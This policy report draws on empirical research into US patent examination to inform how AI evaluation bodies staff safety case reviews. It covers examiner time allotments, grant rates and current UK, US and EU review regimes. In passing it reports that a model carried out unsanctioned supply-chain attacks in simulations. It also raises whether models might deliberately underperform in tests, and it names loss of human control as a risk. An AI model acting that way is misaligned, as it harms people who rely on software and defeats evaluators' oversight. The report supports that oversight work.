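# What research on patent examination implies for staffing AI evaluation bodies

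## How patent examination works and how it compares with reviewing an AI safety case

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the date of filing. Patent examiners, who are engineers and scientists employed by a government office, decide which inventions deserve one. They read the inventor's application, look for earlier work that resembles the invention, and allow or refuse the application. The US Patent and Trademark Office employed 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year it received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

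Governments have also recently begun to hire technical reviewers for AI evaluation bodies, which are government institutes or offices that test advanced AI models or review what their developers claim about safety. A developer can set out such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Patent examiners and safety case reviewers are both public employees with limited time to judge a technical file written by the party that wants approval. Patent offices have done this work for far longer, and economists, lawyers and auditors have measured how it goes wrong. Their results could help in deciding how to staff an AI evaluation body, but whether they apply depends on the details of the two jobs.

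### From filing to decision

An inventor who wants to patent a fishing lure that lights up when it touches water, for example, files an application with two main parts. The specification describes the lure and how to make and use it. The claims set the boundaries of the legal right, so a claim to "a lure with a light inside" would cover far more than a claim to one particular water-activated switch. US law also puts a duty of candour on applicants, so the inventor normally adds an information disclosure statement, which lists the prior art they know to be relevant. Prior art is everything already public (patents, papers, products), and an examiner compares an invention with it to judge whether the invention is new.

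The patent office checks that the application is complete, and contractors classify it by technology. Based on that classification, it goes to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same field. The unit's supervisor then assigns it to one of them more or less at random.

That examiner reads the application and then starts searching. GAO says in one passage that the search takes about half of the 20 hours examiners have on average, and in another that it takes about 40 percent. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, give an average of nineteen hours for everything, including the reading, the search, the written rejection, the replies to the applicant's arguments and often an interview with the applicant's lawyer. An application can spend several years in the office and get only about half a working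 week of examination.

The examiner checks four legal requirements. The invention must be useful and of a kind that the law allows patents on, which excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. It must be new. It must not be an obvious extension of what came before. And the application must describe it fully and clearly enough for a skilled person to make and use it. An examiner can reject the lure for a bad description from the application alone. To reject it as not new, the examiner needs one earlier document that covers the whole claimed invention. Rejecting it as obvious takes the most work. The examiner might find an old patent on a lure with a light in it and a second document on a water-activated switch in a life jacket, and would then have to explain why an ordinary lure designer would have thought to combine them.

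The examiner sends the result to the applicant in a first office action, a written decision that allows or rejects the claims. Some applications pass at this point, but more often the examiner rejects at least some of the claims. The applicant then disputes the rejection or amends the claims, perhaps by narrowing them to a lure that flashes in a certain pattern. The examiner reviews the reply and either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can still appeal to the office's own tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, continue the case with a repeat filing, or give up. An examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection has to grant the patent. Junior examiners need the signature of a primary examiner, a senior colleague with the authority to sign decisions alone. After the grant, competitors can still challenge the patent before the Board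 or in federal court.

### Why the evidence is unusually good

Few kinds of government review leave records as detailed as those of patent examination. Frakes and Wasserman collected data on more than a million applications that the patent office decided between 2002 and 2012, and merged them with staff rosters obtained through freedom of information requests. They could therefore see who handled each application and that examiner's pay grade at the time.

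The near-random assignment matters as much as the volume. Supervisors sometimes depart from chance, for instance to even out backlogs, but former supervisors told Frakes and Wasserman in telephone interviews that they did not weigh an application's merits before assigning it. Two examiners in the same art unit should therefore receive applications of about equal quality. Suppose that each decides 200 applications, and that one grants 80 percent and the other 55 percent. Luck in the draw would typically account for four or five points of that gap, and the rest has to come from the examiners. Leaving luck aside, at least a quarter of the applications would have a different outcome if the other examiner decided them. If each application has a right answer, one examiner is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points, though the grant rates alone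 don't show which examiner is wrong.

Researchers can also follow the same person for years, which changes the results. Lemley and Sampat (2012) looked at 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that more experienced examiners granted more patents. Experience may make examiners more lenient, but promotion may do so too, or the office may have hired more lenient people in earlier years. Data from one month of filings cannot separate these explanations. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with that same examiner's earlier record (a fixed-effects design) and found that grant rates rose with experience at first and later fell.

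### What counts as a wrong decision

The grant rate is the share of decided applications that become patents. It measures leniency, and people often quote it as if it measured error. Dividing the 365,000 grants of 2024 by the 527,000 new applications gives 69 percent, which is not even a proper grant rate, because many of those patents came from applications of earlier years. A properly calculated one would still leave the main question open. Let *v* be the share of applications that deserve a patent, *a* the share of deserving applications that examiners grant, and *w* the share of undeserving ones that they grant. The grant rate is then

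*g* = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *w*

with one number observed and three unknown. A grant rate of 70 percent fits an office where 70 percent of applications deserve a patent and nobody makes a mistake. It fits equally well an office where only 40 percent deserve one, and examiners pass all of those and half of the rest. In that second office three patents in every seven are wrongful approvals, meaning approvals of files that a competent reviewer with enough time would have refused.

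Researchers need a proxy for whether a patent should have been granted. Frakes and Wasserman used decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply essentially similar requirements and spend more on each application. If the US office grants a patent and the other two refuse the same invention, that is a reason to suspect the US grant, but not proof that it was wrong. Applicants choose which inventions to take abroad, presumably the ones they value most, so the check misses the rest. The wording of the claims can also diverge as each office negotiates it, some applicants abandon a foreign application to save money, and foreign examiners make mistakes too. Frakes and Wasserman addressed part of this by testing whether an examiner's patents do worse abroad after a promotion that cuts the time allotted to each application, and found that they do. This comparison removes any bias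 that stays constant, but not one that changes at the same time as the promotion.

Court rulings are a tougher check, because each side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to find what the examiner missed. According to a 2015 study that GAO cites, courts find about 40 percent of the patents challenged before them invalid. But litigants filed only about 3,900 patent suits in US district courts in 2024, and the patents in those suits are far from a random sample. The patent office explains that companies accused of infringement tend to pay for a licence when the patent is strong and fight when it is weak, which would make the 40 percent higher than the share of all patents that are invalid. There may also be some bias in the other direction, since nobody spends money on overturning a bad patent that earns nothing. The law can also change between the grant and the ruling.

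Specialists in the office's quality assurance unit also recheck a random sample of completed office actions. For fiscal year 2023, they found 92 to 98 percent compliance with each of the four requirements, and 84 percent of patents met all four. At 2024 volume, the remaining 16 percent would be about 58,000 patents a year. Random selection gives this review an advantage over those by the courts and foreign offices. But the second reviewer works for the same employer under the same guidance and may well miss the same document the first reviewer missed, so 16 percent is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

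The rate of wrongful approvals could be somewhere between 16 and 40 percent, but this estimate deserves little confidence. The research provides much better evidence about what makes errors more or less common, which is more useful for staffing decisions than the overall rate.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case makes a claim, for example that a model is safe enough to offer to the public, and supports it with evidence and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), names these three parts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth, the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The format took hold earlier in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the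 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a plant or a railway safe.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it stays below a list of capability "red lines". The evidence includes the developer's test results, a report by outside red-teamers (people who try to break the system) and a record of how experts chose the red lines. The case includes a buffer for a year of better tools and prompts and for some additional training. Once the model exceeds that buffer, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not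 claim it is sufficient.

Arguments from inability also stop working once models become capable enough. AISI wrote in 2024 that these arguments sufficed for the models of that time, which lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It added that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The developer of such a model would probably have to argue that its safeguards hold or that it will not use its harmful capabilities, and both are harder to show than inability.

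The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes the regulator does both the checking and the deciding. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, which is the reverse of the rule in patent law.

It is uncertain how well safety cases work. Critics of their use in other industries say they give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though practitioners mostly think well of them. The problem is worse for advanced AI because nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for it, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. The open questions they list include how to word the top-level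 claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests. In late 2026, AISI still described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

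### What the AI bodies do at the end of 2026

None of the three best-known bodies approves safety cases. The EU AI Office receives documents that are close to safety cases and can act on them. The British and American bodies test models and give advice.

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the UK's science ministry. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers and supports companies in their safety-related decisions. The work on safety cases that it announced in 2024 consisted of research into how to structure them, advice to others, and informal evaluation of sketches. Its model tests were meant as early warnings of potential harm, according to the trade association techUK (2024), and not as a seal of approval. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in November, in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry,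 that "AISI is not a regulator". The gaps that the committee listed include statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This may change, because *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. The clause would not create a duty to approve anything.

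The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its mandate as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and help with voluntary standards. It does not mention approving models or reviewing safety cases. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. That year it also assessed Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and worked on a joint project with AISI, according to NIST. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped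 publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Another part of the US government makes something closer to a formal ruling. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold and determines which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access of up to 30 days before they first release such a model to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But the director rules only on whether a model is powerful enough to be covered, not on whether it is safe.

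In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Most of them have signed a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, calls for a Model Report, which is effectively a safety case. In it, the developer justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and states the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and the test results. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. However, the developer only has to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and already has an interim version.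 The procedure does not require the developer to wait for the office's verdict before launching the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

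So "wrongful approval" has a weaker meaning in AI than in patents, at least for now. It means that a body tested a model or read a Model Report and raised no objection, although a competent reviewer with enough time would have, and the model stayed on sale. Approval in the strict sense would need new law. This report therefore compares patent examination with a job that AI evaluation bodies do in part today and that governments may later ask them to do in full.

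### The two jobs side by side

| | US patent examination | Review of AI safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Files per year | About 527,000 | Perhaps 10 to 30 in the EU |
| Hours per file | 19 to 20 on average | No set allotment |
| Standard | Four statutory requirements, refined by courts | Unsettled; under the EU Code developers propose their own criteria |
| Applicants | Many thousands | About 5 to 15 |
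| Cost of a wrongful approval | Higher prices, licence fees, lawsuits | In the worst case mass deaths, possibly with no way back |

The AI figure in the first row is a rough estimate. The drafters of the EU Code assumed that its safety chapter would cover 5 to 15 developers. Under the Code, developers should update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If each developer had one such model, that would mean 10 to 30 reports a year. If each had several, there would be more reports, but the patent office would still have thousands of times as many files.

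An AI evaluation body reviews too few files to learn about its own errors the way patent researchers do. Suppose it reviews 20 files a year and wrongly passes 5 percent of them. It would average one wrongful approval a year, and in about 36 percent of years it would have none. Distinguishing it from a body that made no errors would take many years of data, even if every wrongful approval were recognised. Random assignment would not help much either, because there are only a handful of developers and the staff soon know them well. These limits are the best reason for borrowing evidence from patents.

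The number of files may grow. The EU presumes that a model is in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years unless the Commission updates the criteria. If the AI Office received hundreds of reports a year, it would resemble a patent office more than it does now.

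The difference in standards probably matters more than the difference in volume. Patent examiners complain, with some justice, that case law keeps growing and that the stock of US patents they have to search rose from just under 9 million at the start of 2015 to more than 12 million in 2024. But they still decide whether an invention is new and whether it is obvious, and those questions stay much the same from year to year. Reviewers of safety cases have no such stable questions to answer. The Commons committee put the lack of defined risk thresholds first in its list of gaps.

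A wrongly granted patent can make companies pay for technology that should have been free to use, or force them into court, but the Board or a judge can cancel it later. For AI, Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe as catastrophic an outcome on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot get them back.

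The two jobs differ too much for a general resemblance to justify applying patent findings to AI evaluation. A finding carries over only if its cause is also present there, but the conditions that made the cause measurable don't have to be. Frakes and Wasserman could measure the effect of short time because the US office cuts examiners' hours when it promotes them. Their result is relevant to an AI evaluation body whose reviewers are short of time, even if the body has no such rule. But a result caused by output quotas has little bearing on a body with twenty files and no quota.

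When a finding passes this test, it is reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction in the AI setting. The size of the effect may differ, because the patent percentages come from an office with its own law, pay scale and caseload. When a finding fails the test, an AI evaluation body may still make the same mistake for a different reason.

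## Time per case

Lack of time is probably the best-measured cause of wrongful approvals. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application when it promotes them, which lets researchers measure how the reduction affects their decisions.

### How examiners get their hours

The office gives each technology an expectancy, which is the number of hours that one application should take an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale. Expectancies run from about 19 to about 35 hours, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), a presentation of the appraisal plan for fiscal year 2026. The office then divides the expectancy by a factor for the examiner's grade. The factor is 0.55 at grade 5, 1.0 at grade 12 and 1.35 at grade 14, so a beginner gets almost two and a half times as long as a senior colleague for the same application. Examiners also have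 a pass mark, the share of the output goal they must reach for a rating of "fully successful". Together these give the time an examiner can afford to spend:

hours per application = expectancy ÷ (grade factor × pass mark)

In fiscal 2025, a grade 15 examiner in a field with a 35-hour expectancy had about 27.3 hours per application, based on a factor of 1.35 and a pass mark of 95 percent (35 ÷ (1.35 × 0.95)). For fiscal 2026, the office raised the factor to 1.45 and the pass mark to 100 percent, which cut the time to about 24.1 hours (35 ÷ 1.45), a loss of about three hours, or 12 percent. An average examiner spends about 77 percent of paid time, or roughly 1,600 hours a year, on examination. At that rate, the grade 15 examiner must now complete 66 applications a year instead of 59. A grade 14 examiner, whose factor stayed at 1.35, goes from 27.3 hours per application to 25.9.

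These hours are an average, not a limit. An examiner may spend 40 hours on a hard application but has to make up the time on others. The office strongly encourages examiners to meet their targets every two weeks. Examiners can get an extra hour for some things that slow them down, such as an interview with the applicant or unusually long claims.

The office measures output in counts, and one application is normally worth two. According to GAO, the first office action earns 1.25 counts and later steps earn up to 0.5 each. In the example above, the first action earns about 15 of the 24 hours, and everything after it earns about nine. This split rewards the complete and thorough first actions that the office wants. But some applicants rewrite their claims heavily after the first rejection, and the examiner must then assess what may be nearly a new invention in a fraction of the original time.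 One examiner told GAO that a final rejection earned four hours.

The underlying allotments hardly changed between 1976 and 2010, when the office added two hours per application. The prior art kept growing over those 34 years, so examiners had more to search in about the same time.

### What happens when the hours shrink

Each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10 to 15 percent. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner had 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman treated these cuts as something close to an experiment. Their main analysis covers 1,158,689 applications and nearly 9,000 examiners, and the equation behind it is, in simplified form,

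grant = examiner + year + grade + experience + chance

where "grant" is 1 if the application became a patent and 0 if it did not. The examiner term absorbs whatever stays the same about a person, such as a strict or generous temperament. The year term absorbs changes that affect the whole office. The grade term is then the change in the same person's grant rate after a promotion. The table shows Frakes and Wasserman's estimates in percentage points, relative to grade 7.

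| Grade | Hours, AI field | Hours, average of all fields | Grant rate | Grant rate, allowing for experience | Obviousness as a share of rejections | Patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 39.5 | 23.9 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 21.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −0.6 | −4.8 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 19.2 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −2.4 | −5.6 |
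| 13 | 27.5 | 16.7 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −2.8 | −6.3 |
| 13, may sign first actions | 25.3 | 15.5 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 14.1 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −5.0 | −7.0 |

The grant rate rises by 18.6 percentage points between grades 7 and 14 without a control for experience, and by 10.3 points with one. Most examiners pass through the lowest grades within a year or so, which makes the effect of promotion at those grades hard to separate from the effect of a year's practice. Frakes and Wasserman therefore give a range of 10 to 19 points. Even the lower figure is large relative to the average grant rate in their data, which was 68 percent.

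The other measures suggest that examiners skip some of the work when they are short of time. Obviousness rejections, which take the most work, become a smaller share of all rejections. The examiner's share of the prior art that a patent cites also falls by 2 to 5 percentage points, from an average of 55 percent, and the applicant's share rises by the same amount. Frakes and Wasserman call the citation share a crude measure of search effort, partly because it exists only for applications that became patents, and promotions change which applications are granted.

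The best evidence on quality comes from comparison with foreign offices. Of about 172,000 sampled US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, 44 percent were granted in both places. Patents that an examiner granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both than those the same examiner granted at grade 7.

The seven-point drop is an average over all of an examiner's patents, including those that would have passed at any grade, so it understates how weak the additional patents are. To illustrate with invented starting figures, suppose that an examiner at grade 7 grants 55 of every 100 applications, and that half of those patents also succeed in both foreign offices. At grade 14 the same examiner grants 65, of which 43 percent succeed. Foreign successes rise only from 27.5 to about 28, so the ten extra patents add almost none. The seven-point estimate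 has a margin of error of about four points either way. If the true drop is only about three points, about three of the ten extra patents would succeed abroad, which is still worse than the one in two for the rest.

This evidence is weakened, however, by the fact that nearly five of the seven points appear by grade 11, where promotion and experience are hardest to tell apart. From grade 12 to grade 14, foreign success drops by only another 1.4 points, while the grant rate rises by more than five. It is fairly safe to conclude that shorter hours lead to more grants. The additional patents are probably mostly bad, but this is less certain.

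Frakes and Wasserman also found that examiners' grant rates jump at each promotion and eventually drift down again. Examiners who have spent nine years or more at grade 14 have grant rates over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached it, although their pay has risen. If examiners simply became more lenient with age or pay, their grant rates would rise gradually throughout their careers. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until a promotion takes away some of the time they need to do so.

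According to a 2014 post on the patent law blog Written Description, examiners who stay longer at a grade may differ from those who are promoted quickly, so the decline within grades may not hold for everyone. But the decline also appears at grade 14, where the quickly promoted examiners end up too.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the office promotes examiners just when they begin to grant more, which could happen because generous examiners get through files faster. Among examiners with at least four years of data on each side of their promotion to grade 14, the grant rate did not rise in the years before the promotion, and it rose by 1.8 percentage points in the two years after it. Examiners who climbed quickly were also no more lenient than those who climbed slowly. The incoming applications did not change much with promotion, at least in the two respects that Frakes and Wasserman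 could check. The share with earlier filings in Europe and Japan stayed flat, and the share from large applicants stayed flat from grade 11 upwards.

The estimated size of the effect depends on when the examiner's grade is measured, because many applications take years and the examiner may be promoted in the meantime. Frakes and Wasserman normally used the grade at the final decision. When they used the grade at the first office action, the increase in grants was smaller, and they regard that result as a lower bound.

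Each additional hour of allotted time is associated with a grant rate 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points lower. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if all examiners had as much time per case as those at grade 7. They assume that examiners with enough time would mostly decide correctly. Without that assumption, fewer grants could mean that more good inventions go unprotected. Whether the extra time would be worth its cost is a separate question.

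### Less time or less supervision

Examiners at grade 13 can earn the authority to sign first office actions alone, and at grade 14 they may sign everything. They therefore get less supervision as they get less time per case, and the lighter supervision might be why they grant more. A review body needs more hours per file if time is the cause, but if supervision is the cause, it could keep the hours as they are and have a colleague countersign.

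Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates already rise in the grades below, where the formal supervision rules do not change. They concede that supervisors may relax informally as an examiner moves up. But obviousness rejections fall the most after a promotion, while other kinds only level out, and they argue that this fits a shortage of time better than shirking. This isn't very convincing, because an examiner who was shirking would also drop the most laborious task first.

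Their argument from timing is better. The grant rate jumps after a promotion and then declines over several years. An examiner gradually adjusting to a shorter time allotment would naturally produce that pattern. Supervisors would produce it only if they became more lenient as soon as they promoted someone and then slowly became stricter again, which seems unlikely.

Supervision may explain part of the rise in grant rates when examiners have less time per application. In Frakes and Wasserman's figures, which control for experience, the grant rate rises by about 0.6 percentage points for each hour lost between grades 7 and 13, and by about 1.4 points for each hour lost over the next two promotions, which bring signing authority. An hour may matter more when fewer are left, or the second signers may have been catching mistakes before examiners could sign alone. The figures fit both explanations,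 so a review body would be unwise to assume that generous hours make a second reader unnecessary.

Some of what looks like leniency may also be skill. Senior examiners allow more applications at the first action, which critics have taken for rubber-stamping, but an examiner can correct the claims with the applicant's agreement and allow the corrected version straight away. Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, concluded that examiners learn to use these "examiner's amendments", and that this accounts for most of the rise in first-action allowances without a loss of quality. Part of the test was whether the claims changed as much as in applications that were rejected first. The journal version is deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*.

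This is a good reason not to treat every quick approval as careless. But it does not explain why the patents an examiner approves after a promotion do worse in Europe and Japan than those the same examiner approved before it. Wilson-deGrazia also still found a difference in examination quality between junior examiners and those at grade 14.

### When the office gave time back

In 2019 the patent office reviewed its time allotments, decided that they hurt quality, and raised examination time by about 9 percent on average. The office now sets the time based on all the technologies an application involves, the number of claims, the length of the specification and the size of the applicant's information disclosure statement. It told GAO that 27 percent fewer office actions have broken the patentability rules since the change.

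That figure comes from random checks of about 12,000 office actions a year. Reviewers found at least one fault in 2,708 of them in fiscal 2020 and in 1,984 in fiscal 2023, so the error rate fell from 22.5 to 16.5 percent. This is a real improvement, but it is poor evidence about the effect of giving examiners more time. All examiners received the extra time from the beginning of fiscal 2020, so both years in the comparison come after the change, and no group kept the old hours as a control. In the meantime, the office also rewrote its appraisal plan to put more weight on quality and added AI features to its search system.

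The pattern of improvement also doesn't suggest that extra time was the main cause. If it had been, obviousness decisions should have improved the most, since they need the most work. Errors in those decisions fell by about 30 percent, less than the roughly 40 percent fall in errors about clear disclosure, which an examiner can judge without any search.

GAO criticised the office for never rigorously evaluating what the added time achieved. The office could have learned a lot by giving the added time to half of its art units a year before the others.

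For its 2025 audit, GAO also held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. They were clearly not satisfied with the 9 percent. In most of the groups, examiners said they often lack the time to complete a thorough search. In all six, examiners said it is difficult to get extra hours for a hard application, and one called asking for them "a cardinal sin". They also described working without pay to meet their targets. Some mentioned colleagues who take paid leave and spend it on applications, because leave lowers the output the office expects.

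Employees have an interest in describing their quota as too high, and GAO did not measure how common work during leave is. But if unpaid work is widespread, examinations take longer than the official figure of about 20 hours per application, which would make that figure too low for others to use as a guide.

The patent office disagrees that examiners have too little time. Its officials told GAO that more time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied with current speed and quality. They also said that over 45 percent of examiners produced more than 103 percent of their goal in fiscal 2023, and that fewer than 6 percent fell below 88 percent, which the office considers unacceptable. These figures show that most examiners can meet the quota, but the complaint is about what they leave out to meet it. Applicants' satisfaction is also weak evidence that examiners have enough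 time, since applicants generally want a patent.

The point about diminishing returns is more serious. Returns must diminish eventually, because an examiner would find little in the two-hundredth hour of a search. Longer examinations also mean higher fees or longer queues. But the office currently allows only about 20 hours per case, and in Frakes and Wasserman's estimates that allow for experience, losing an hour matters most where examiners have the least time. Those are the senior examiners, subject to the caveat about supervision, and the cuts for fiscal 2026 fall on them.

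### Time pressure without a quota

An AI evaluation body has too few cases to need a count system, and the pressure on its reviewers comes mainly from release dates. The developer sets the release date, and a warning is much less useful after release than before, especially if the developer has published the weights.

A release date can lead to undeserved approvals, as a quota can. Frakes and Wasserman expected examiners with less time to grant more patents, not just to make more mistakes in both directions, because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they find a ground for rejection. Their argument therefore applies only when reviewers have too little time for a full review and an unfinished review ends in approval. The second condition holds for AI evaluation bodies today, because a model goes on sale unless somebody objects. If a future law kept a model off the market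 until reviewers had finished, too little review time would, in theory, cause delays instead.

Whether the first condition holds depends partly on how long reviewers have the model. The voluntary US framework allows "up to 30 days" of access, which is about 21 working days at most, and sets no minimum. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't guarantee the AI Office any time with the Model Report before launch, so people may already be using the model while the office reads the report. In Britain, AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access and for the length of each test.

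In a 30-day window, five people assigned to one model for 21 working days have 840 staff hours, about 42 times as much as a patent examiner has for an application. Whether that is enough depends on how much work there is, and some of the work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. A test in which an AI agent runs for a week takes a week, however many people the body employs. If the developer changes the model halfway through, the reviewers may have to repeat their tests in the days that remain.

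Hiring more reviewers therefore helps less when the time pressure comes from a release date than when it comes from a quota. A rule about when the 30 days run would probably help more. The period could start only when reviewers have the final model, full access and the complete safety case, and could stop if the developer changes any of them. The complaints in GAO's focus groups also support granting extra time by rule, for example when a model crosses a new capability threshold, so that reviewers do not have to ask a supervisor for a favour.

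Patent examiners used to finish a disproportionate share of their work just before a quota period ended. In 2011 the patent office kept the two-week quota but added rewards for moving work along continuously. Frakes and Wasserman studied the effects in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024), using more than 7 million applications, according to NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity*. Managerial Econ's *Smoothing the Incentives of Patent Examiners* (2024) reports that the end-of-period bunching disappeared almost completely and average waiting times fell considerably, with no corresponding loss of accuracy.

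An AI evaluation body could try something similar by having developers submit evidence in stages during development instead of all at once before launch. The result is less reassuring about the release date itself, because an examiner close to a quota deadline can finish an easy application and leave a hard one for the next period, while a reviewer with only one model to evaluate can't switch to another.

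The work needed to evaluate each model is also growing. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks models can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Most of the tasks involve software.

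To find a model's limit, evaluators need tasks about as hard as it can manage, and they normally time those tasks by having skilled people attempt them. Thirty attempts take 30 hours of skilled work if the tasks are one hour long, but 810 hours if they are 27 hours long, which is nearly all the time the five reviewers have in a month. If the doubling continues at METR's rate, the limit will be about ten times higher after a year. A single attempt at a 270-hour task would then take one person almost seven working weeks, longer than the 30-day window.

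This calculation is only meant to show the direction of the change. A body can prepare tasks in advance and reuse them for several models, and much of a safety case does not involve timing people on software problems. The trend could also slow. But someone still has to prepare the tasks, and if the trend continues at roughly its present rate, they become too easy within months. The patent office operated with nearly the same time allotments for 34 years, but a fixed 30-day window would probably become inadequate much sooner.

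Reviewers may get some of this time back by handing routine work to AI systems. The patent office has tried this on a small scale, and by September 2023 its examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with AI search features. In the office's surveys, though, examiners said the available AI tools made examination take longer and were not yet useful. Models have improved so much since then that this complaint may no longer apply. A more lasting problem is that the office counted how often examiners used the tools but never assessed whether they found better prior art. An AI evaluation body that expects to save time this way should measure the savings and the errors before it plans for fewer hours.

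## Expertise and differences between reviewers

Even with equal and sufficient time, two patent examiners can decide the same application differently because one knows the field better or learned the job under a stricter director. An AI evaluation body needs to know how large such differences can get before it lets one reviewer decide a case alone.

### How much depends on the examiner

Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003), in *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, were among the first to measure how much examiners differ. They interviewed about 20 current and former examiners and as many patent lawyers. One interviewee said that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". Some examiners, for instance, acknowledged that the office's instruction in the 1990s to treat applicants as customers had changed how they dealt with applicants' lawyers, while others said it had made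 no difference.

Cockburn and colleagues studied 182 patents that the US appeals court for patent cases ruled on between 1997 and 2000. The court found just over half of them invalid. The researchers identified the 136 primary examiners who handled these patents and reconstructed their careers from almost 300,000 patents.

The examiner's experience and workload at the time of the grant had no detectable effect on the court's ruling, but the court more often struck down patents granted by examiners whose patents attract many citations. A patent is cited when later patents list it as prior art, and some examiners' patents are cited more than twice as often as the average. These examiners may be generous, allowing broad claims that overlap with many later inventions. Or they may work in fast-moving fields, where patents attract many citations and the legal standards are still unsettled. The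 working paper, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2002), stressed generosity, but the published version leaves both explanations open.

The result on experience is weak evidence. The examiners in the sample averaged nearly 19 years of experience, so there were few beginners to compare them with. The sample was also small, at 182 patents, and unusual, because parties tend to settle clear cases long before an appeal.

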